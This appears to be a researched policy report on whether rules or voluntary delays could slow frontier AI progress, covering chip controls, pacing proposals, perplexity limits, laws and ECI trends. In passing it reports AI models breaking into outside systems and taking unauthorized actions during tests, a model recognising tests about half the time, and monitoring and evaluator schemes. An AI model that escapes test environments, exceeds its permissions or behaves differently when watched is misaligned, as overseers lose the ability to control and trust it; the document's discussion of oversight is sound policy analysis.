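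The most restrictive chip design builds one approved model's weights into the circuit. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that such chips already exist, but that new models replace old ones too quickly for the chips to be attractive. A pause would solve that problem. Capability could still improve somewhat during a pause, since users could run existing models for longer on hard problems and connect them to better tools.

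Existing chips that can train models would remain a danger for some years. Governments would have to register them, verify that nobody was training models on them, and retire them as inference-only chips became available. Fithian thinks registration is realistic because the chips are expensive and businesses declare them to claim tax savings. Some of these chips could stay in use at internationally governed research centres.

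The paper argues that governments could enforce the pause because so few companies can supply what an advanced chip factory needs. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and their mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. A handful of governments could therefore cut off the supply of new training chips. As old chips were taken out of use, the world would have less computing power for a renewed race, the opposite of what happens in Gan's model.

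The paper assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has paused. Fithian says that export restrictions could slow a superpower that refused, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder. The supply chain therefore gives governments a good way to police an agreement, but much less power to force a country into one.

### Why rules on large facilities might work

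Both camps assume that frontier training needs a few large, visible facilities, so a rule covering them would reach nearly everyone at the frontier. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. Fithian says that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips at one site for four to six months. Sacks made a similar point in June 2025 while playing down fears of chip smuggling. In PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*, he describes server racks that are eight feet tall, weigh two tons and are easy to locate.

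Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic are less confident. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), they warn that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" because their inputs have many other uses. Both claims can be true, because a satellite can find a data centre but can't tell whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Satellite images are therefore enough to check a ban on building data centres, but checking a ban on training requires inspectors or monitoring equipment inside them.

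The visible facilities may also become less necessary. If training methods kept becoming 3.5 times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 2,300 in three years and fewer than 200 in five. A pause would slow this improvement by limiting experiments, but even if methods took twice as long to improve, fewer than 200 chips would be enough within ten years. The hardwired pause proposal acknowledges this problem and says the pause's length depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggest that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police.

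### The milder bills in Congress

Most proposals in Congress are far milder than any of these plans. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) relays a Reuters account of the main ones. Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards. Senators from both parties are negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court. Another bipartisan bill would let the homeland security secretary suspend or shut down AI products. That last power could be severe in an emergency, but none of these proposals would routinely stop companies from training better models.

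Sacks replies that mild rules will lead to strict ones. He is certain that Democrats will push hard for legislation, and expects the result to be a federal department that reviews every frontier model and blocks its release until the company addresses the department's concerns. His greatest fear about such a department is political censorship. At least one incoming senator, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, campaigned for a similar agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause. Others who oppose heavy regulation are more hopeful. Writing for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, and sees a chance for a light law that meets the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

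Supporters of a pause mostly accept the objection and conclude that the bills are too weak. They say the same of the legislation Amodei outlined on 30 November, which includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI said nothing in the outline would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project warned that companies could continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval. Supporters of a pause therefore make much the same forecast about mild rules as people who expect rapid progress to continue, so they campaign for stricter ones. Holliday thinks the political limits could shift quickly if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure.

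## The view that rules can slow progress moderately while it stays fast

Supporters of pacing want rules that slow AI progress without stopping it. Many of them work at the companies that would have to follow those rules. In the summer of 2026 they asked for the means to slow down, and by November some had proposed laws and numerical measures. They usually compare a slowdown with the much faster progress they expect once AI automates AI research, so some predict that AI would still improve faster than it does today even if the slowdown succeeded.

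### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essays

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later more than 1,300. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research.

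The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and this helped people with different views to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. The 1,300 signatures are therefore good evidence that people inside the industry want the option to slow down, but they don't show what the signatories think would happen if somebody used it.

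In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who also signed, as saying that most signatories Ball knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Samuel Hammond, another supporter, expects full automation of AI research to produce a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. If Hammond is right, rules could prevent almost all of that acceleration and AI would still improve faster than it does now. Without such an acceleration, any slowdown would make AI improve more slowly than it does today.

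OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

In September, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on standards and limits, and that the democracies then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He thinks calls for a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later systems. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from models. He would like an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and predicts that progress would still seem fast.

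Whether progress would still be rapid by the 7-point test depends on how far away those critical levels are. If they are 28 points above the current ECI frontier, reaching them would take two years at 14 points a year. One extra year would reduce the pace to about 9 points a year, and two would reduce it to exactly 7. If they are only 14 points away, one extra year would reduce the pace to 7 and two would reduce it to below 5. If AI assistance has already doubled the pace to 28 points a year, a 28-point gap would take one year to close without rules, and adding two years would still leave a pace of about 9. Amodei's prediction is therefore plausible if progress has accelerated or the danger is further away, but delaying a danger that is one year away by two years would slow progress severely.

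### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a US law with five main elements. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he no longer thinks steering AI in the right direction is enough without also slowing down. The law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI, which describes the five elements in detail.

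Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to report serious incidents. Assessment before internal use matters because companies can use a model in their own research long before customers see it. The requirement would still let a company proceed once it had examined the risks.

Stricter rules would have government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and national security, and for the risk that people lose control of them. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Amodei compared this kind of regulation to the inspections that aircraft must pass.

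Embedded evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. They would detect whether a company had skipped an assessment, run a forbidden training job or used a new model too early, but would not need to stop research themselves. In a September essay, Amodei called them the key to verifying any commitment to pacing. He wrote that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

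The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. Amodei wants to prevent a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He distinguishes AI that assists human developers from full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could become possible soon. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait.

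The last element is capability thresholds, which a qualified agency would set. Amodei suggests no values. The thresholds are the element most likely to make the slowdown more than moderate, because they block training and deployment until the safety conditions are met, and nobody knows how long that will take. A waiting period, by contrast, ends after a fixed number of days unless the agency extends it.

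Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, and he would keep companies liable for harm they caused through carelessness even if they complied with the rules. He also wants export controls on chips, so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead to China.

### Why thresholds rather than compute limits

Amodei also considers a law limiting the computing power that companies devote to improving capability, but he prefers thresholds. In June, Anthropic gave one reason to distrust compute as a measure. It proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and have very large revenues or research budgets. It suggested eventually replacing the compute figure with a capability test, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time. That proposal concerned which companies the rules should cover, but a limit on compute would have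 the same problem and would gradually become looser as methods improve.

A limit of 10^26 training calculations would not have affected most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Most took fewer calculations than that to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

Thresholds also suit pacing better because they reward safety work. A company that made its models much safer could continue under a threshold, but would get no more computing power to train its next model under a fixed compute limit. The disadvantage is that a regulator can count chips more easily than it can measure what a model can do.

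### Pachocki's limit based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes a measure that laboratories could use for shared limits. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Researchers then test it on text that they kept out of the training data. If the model gives a probability pᵢ to each token that actually comes next, then over N tokens

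log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

This is also called the pretraining loss, and lower values mean better predictions. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37%. OpenAI's published scores come from tests on its internal code.

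| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Pachocki expects major new abilities but does not know which |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once they reached the milestone, developers would set a new limit and milestone. Pachocki mainly worries that AI will start making fundamental improvements to pretraining, possibly as soon as 2027, and that safety research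 will not keep up.

Perplexity may be a steadier measure than benchmarks because it does not depend on a list of tasks. By the time of GPT-4, models were close to the maximum score on the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, while OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. Using perplexity also does not require guessing which dangerous ability will appear next. However, equal improvements in perplexity do not bring equal gains in ability. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects improvements in perplexity to shrink as models approach that limit, while each small improvement brings a larger jump in ability.

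Companies are also hard to compare, because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft has made one such comparison. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, with the same tokens, and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that other companies may need shared test data and a measure that does not depend on tokens.

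The most serious weakness, which Pachocki admits, is that perplexity does not measure improvements made after pretraining. Reasoning step by step greatly increases a model's ability without changing its perplexity. Kaplan (2026) took up this problem on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

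Kaplan's first objection is that a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, a stronger model. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, while o3 scored 149. GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model like o3, both had a loss of about 0.904, yet scored 127 and 142.5. The second objection, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports, is that companies could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. Kaplan thinks that stage may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

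History suggests the first objection is serious. Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit of 0.87 adopted when GPT-4 appeared would apparently have blocked none of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2. Yet capability, as measured by the ECI, rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5. Pretraining began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3, so a perplexity limit would probably matter more now than it would have in 2024. But it would slow progress reliably only if other measures covered the later stages of training.

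Kaplan recommends adding measurements of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is compatible with Pachocki's proposal, which allows for other measurements.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a broader plan on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay. They would raise the limit on superintelligence in steps as safety improved. Companies would first have to show that people could see and understand what a model was doing. Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on standards, but UA.News notes that they do not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply.

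### The Institute for Progress's more cautious version

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are less sure that pacing will be needed. They find good evidence that companies are moving towards fully automated AI research, and cite a simple METR model in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But they find it unclear how much automation would speed up progress. Computing power could run short, new ideas could become harder to find, or skill at problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. In any of these cases, capability might keep growing only at its current rate.

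They therefore want the government to prepare now and to intervene only if automation passes a threshold at which it is likely to pose severe risks. Fist and colleagues set five conditions for the preparatory measures. They should:

- cover only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear;
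- avoid putting cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating regulatory powers that somebody is likely to misuse.

Their 23 recommendations include more expertise in government, technology for verifying agreements, and stronger defences against harm from AI. They also want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. They encourage companies to share the science itself but do not want the law to require it. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. None of these measures would take much computing power or research time away from building better models.

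Past the threshold, the effect on the pace of progress would depend on how much computing power companies moved from the riskiest research to safety work and wider use of existing AI. The AI Futures Project's plan takes a similar approach but would leave 5% of computing power for capability work, which would slow progress far more than moving, say, one-fifth of it elsewhere. Wider use might also increase revenue, which companies could later spend on computing.

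Fist and Khan think good preparation might let capabilities advance faster than they do today while keeping the risks under control. They also think preparation protects against a political backlash, which could lead to blunt measures such as broad bans on new data centres. But they are uncertain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, partly because governments could carry it out badly.

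### Objections and replies

Nobody has set a schedule for pacing. The employees gave no date for using the tools they requested, Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, and Pachocki gives none for the first limit. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's six-week training delay, pointing out that outsiders never saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Zvi quotes a line from Anthropic's share prospectus that adds to the doubt, in which the company tells investors that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

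Supporters can reply that a fixed calendar would defeat the purpose, because safety research might take much more or less time than anyone expects. Embedded evaluators could check a company's schedule, and the proposed waiting period at least has a specified length. These points answer the complaint about policy better than the one about forecasting, because without dates or thresholds, a prediction that progress "will still seem fast" is compatible with almost any outcome short of a halt.

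Measurement is a problem even if everyone wants to cooperate. Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, but he still prefers pacing to a pause, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Using several measures, as Kaplan suggests, would make the limits harder to evade, but regulators would need to decide what happens when the measures disagree, and that choice could affect the pace of progress as much as the limits themselves. If crossing any one limit stopped a model, a single faulty test could hold up a laboratory, but if a model had to cross all of them before being stopped, a company could keep advancing by staying below the one that is easiest to manipulate.

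Many critics suspect that the companies want rules because they would profit from them. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion grew in October 2026 after a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked. The bill would have overridden some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI says that Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, despite what Amodei writes in his essays. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people distrust the industry.

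The details of Amodei's proposal also count somewhat against the accusation. Smaller companies would be exempt, and capability thresholds would stop the leaders first, which would give their rivals time to catch up. But companies with influence over a law could weaken it during drafting. They would probably resist thresholds that stopped them from training and accept tests they already run. Progress would then stay rapid because the rules did little.

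Zvi worries mainly that the rules may have little effect even if companies obey them on paper. In a response to Amodei's November essay, Zvi supports risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law and kept a separate one for its own decisions. The major laboratories already test their models before release, so requiring it by law would change little unless a bad result had consequences. Zvi also reports that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

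Amodei proposes making compliance compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, and letting regulators block a model. Test results would then have consequences, and evaluators could report violations to a regulator. But regulators would still have to decide which risks are unacceptable. A lenient standard would leave the laboratories working much as they do now, while a strict one could stop training until the safety problems were solved.

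## Did progress slow after the rules and voluntary delays so far?

The ECI frontier shows no slowdown after any of the AI rules adopted so far. This is weak evidence about stricter rules, because existing rules mostly require companies to document, test and report on models they would have built anyway. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back development more directly by delaying some of their own training, but the delays lasted only weeks.

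### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. For the first year, the European Commission could not fine companies for ignoring these duties. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines.

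According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act. The duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment and credit-scoring software, moved to December 2027, and makers of products that contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. These postponements make it easier to use AI in Europe but have little to do with building frontier models. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, and the amendment gave the AI Office broader powers of investigation.

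California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, does not give anyone the power to stop a model. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks of using their models internally.

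New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar disclosure duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original version would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Compliance with the law cannot explain any change in the pace of progress before 2027, although companies may have prepared for it.

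China has the oldest of these rules and the only one that routinely requires approval before release. Since 15 August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering them to the Chinese public. Much of the assessment concerns political and other prohibited content. Under the technical standard, companies test a model's answers with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The rule does not apply to research and development until a company offers the result to the public, so a company can train a stronger model while an older one waits for approval.

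The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and creates no legal duties. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it calls for internal controls during training and deployment, a separate internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

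| Rule | In effect since | What could hold up a new model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | The AI Office can demand corrections and restrict sales in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Nothing directly; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Nothing directly; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
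| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | A public launch may need a security assessment and registration |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Nothing, unless a company's own board or auditors object |

### The ECI frontier before and after

GPT-5, which scores 150 on the ECI, came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU duties took effect, so it makes a convenient dividing point. OpenAI must have done nearly all the work on it before the duties applied. The starting value below comes from Epoch AI's fitted line, and the others are scores of individual models.

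| Period | Frontier score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 137.3 to 150 | 14.1 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | 150 to 162.5 | 14.9 |
| June to November 2026 | 162.5 to 174 | About 27 |

The pace was nearly the same in the year before the EU duties and in the ten months after them. California's law took effect in the middle of the second period and did not visibly change the pace either, since every record-setting model up to June 2026 stayed within about 2 points of a single straight line. In the third period, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers and the companies signed the White House Accord. Progress seems to have been fastest then, but the figure of 27 is unreliable because Epoch AI changed its method.

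These scores could hide a moderate slowdown. Claude Fable 5's score is uncertain, so the true pace from GPT-5 to June 2026 could have been anywhere from about 11 to 19 points a year. If the pace would have been 15 points a year without the rules but was 12 with them, it would still fall within that range. A drop to 7 points a year would have been visible, because the frontier would have reached only about 156 by June.

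Even a large slowdown from rules or delays could be hidden because AI assistance sped up progress at the same time. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, though the estimate applies to well-specified tasks, Tech Trenches reports. METR attributed about 80% of the gain to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If AI assistance doubled a company's pace while a new rule cut it by a fifth, the company would still advance 60% faster than before, and a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that the rule had sped up progress.

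A better test would compare similar frontier developers, some regulated and some not. But the leading American companies sell largely the same models in Europe, California and everywhere else, so one place's rules can affect the models sold everywhere. Chinese developers aren't a clean comparison either, because they have their own rules and face export controls on chips. Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adopted voluntary safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, before any US or EU law required them. Any slowdown those frameworks caused would have begun before August 2025, so it would not appear as a change on that date.

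The content of the rules is better evidence of their effect than the graph. Requiring companies to publish a framework or report an incident diverts almost no computing power and few researchers, and no Western rule makes a company wait before training, so these rules are unlikely to have slowed progress much. The comparison therefore supports the forecast that AI can keep advancing rapidly under disclosure rules, but it is almost no evidence about the effects of compute limits or capability thresholds.

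### Delays that companies chose

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

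This was a delay in release, and Anthropic's own staff had access to an early version from 24 February, according to a passage from the model's safety documentation quoted by forum user joanv. They could use it in their work for more than three months before the public could. The delay may also have kept progress out of the ECI. If the February version was as capable as the one released in June, it was about 4.6 points above the trend at the time. It was probably weaker, since Anthropic had four more months to improve it.

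Safety may not have been the only reason for waiting. Amodei listed the Mythos delay among nine decisions he said had cost Anthropic commercially. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that they were costly but suspects other legitimate considerations forced some of them. A company might also hold back a very large model because it lacks the chips to serve it cheaply, and waiting is less risky when no rival has a model as good.

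OpenAI's delay directly affected development. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities in OpenAI's safety framework.

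Right after the incident, OpenAI had also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work in which they could run code or reach the internet. It reviewed these jobs one by one. Some resumed quickly, but in mid-August a significant number involving Astra were still waiting for safer computing environments. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first. Smaller training runs continued throughout, so the stop was partial even within OpenAI.

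80,000 Hours (2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe. The pause ended when OpenAI released the model anyway. The company did stop the rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

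Anthropic also slowed some training that summer. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, it paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by 1 September, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic said it had used the time to install real-time monitoring and make its test environments harder to escape.

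Anthropic's latest delay comes at an earlier stage of model building, pretraining. The company has moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, at least six weeks later, and will wait longer if its safety work is not ready. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as calling the extra time "very substantial in a race" whose leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

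| Delay | Length | Main stated reason | What it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos models | February to June 2026 | Safeguards against cyberattacks | General release |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Two weeks in summer 2026; longer for the largest run | Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber abilities | Development |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer 2026; longer for some | Unauthorized actions by its models | Development |
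| Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least six weeks, from November 2026 | Protection of weights and better alignment | Development |

At 14 points a year, two weeks of lost progress amounts to about half a point on the ECI, and six weeks to about 1.6 points. Both are smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. They are also upper estimates, because a company's researchers can improve their methods while a large training run is on hold. One company's delay sets the frontier back even less when a rival is close behind.

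Events in the autumn fit this arithmetic. Claude Fable 5.2 set its record in November, about five months ahead of the earlier trend, although Anthropic had paused part of its training in the summer. The model might have been better or arrived earlier without the pause, but the frontier still advanced rapidly. The delay in pretraining cannot have affected any score yet, because the delayed model does not exist. Any effect will appear in 2027.

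### What outsiders can verify

Nearly everything known about these delays comes from the companies. Tech Trenches criticized the absence of the original pretraining schedule. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether safety work delayed the run or whether it would have started late anyway. The same is true of OpenAI's largest run, because the August announcement gave neither the original start date nor a new one.

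The public can see little of a slowdown while it is happening, as the summer of 2026 showed. On 14 August, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training after the July incidents. The statements may be compatible, since the first was about the need for a general pause and the second was about particular training environments, but anyone judging Anthropic's pace by the August statement would have missed the slowdown.

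Anthropic's share prospectus is better evidence than its essays, because misleading investors carries legal penalties. The company filed it on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei announced the six-week delay. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company also warned that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors. Tech Trenches, though very critical of the company, accepts for this reason that Anthropic did postpone something. The prospectus does not show how much the delay mattered, or whether chips and data were ready in November.

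The two accounts also emphasize different purposes. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic told investors that the postponement was meant to protect the model's weights and its intellectual property. Amodei later added alignment as a main purpose. Protecting trade secrets serves a company's commercial interest, so the delay is not entirely a sacrifice of profit for public safety.

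Customers saw little sign of a slowdown. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* said in mid-September that none of the companies calling for restraint had named a model it would delay as a result. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing and Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Products on sale in the autumn were trained earlier, so their arrival on time does not rule out a slowdown in unreleased work.

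Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), he asks for predictable pacing that outsiders can verify across the industry. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could check its schedule, but this helps forecasters only if the evaluators may publish what they learn.

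### What safety work takes from capability work

Published estimates of the cost of AI laws are of little use for frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that making a high-risk AI system worth €170,000 comply with the AI Act would cost about €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, which is at most about 9% of the system's value. But providers of general-purpose models have different duties, and documentation costs don't rise in proportion to training costs.

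The largest AI companies could easily afford the fines for ignoring California's law, but the EU's fines are large enough to give them good reason to pay for a compliance team. Anthropic had revenue of about $35 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about 15 minutes of that revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be about $1 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

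Staff transfers give a better idea of how much companies devote to safety beyond what the law requires. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in April 2026, and gave some pretraining researchers security tasks. Each reassigned team had to meet security goals before returning to its old work. In the autumn the company moved dozens more technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that over 100 others are now moving too, including senior technical leaders.

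Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If "dozens" means about 50, the transfers add up to roughly 300 people, or 6% of the staff. That share could overstate or understate the effect on capability work. The product engineers were not training new models, and some may have returned to their old jobs. But the autumn transfers came mainly from the teams that improve capability, and losing a senior research leader may matter more than losing several other employees.

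The best figure for computing power is OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token, and automated investigators, which use more compute, check whatever looks suspicious. If OpenAI monitored all its research computing and had a fixed amount of compute, it would have to cut research by a sixth to make room for the monitoring. Monitoring's actual share of compute is smaller because the system covers only some work, mainly tasks in which models use tools.

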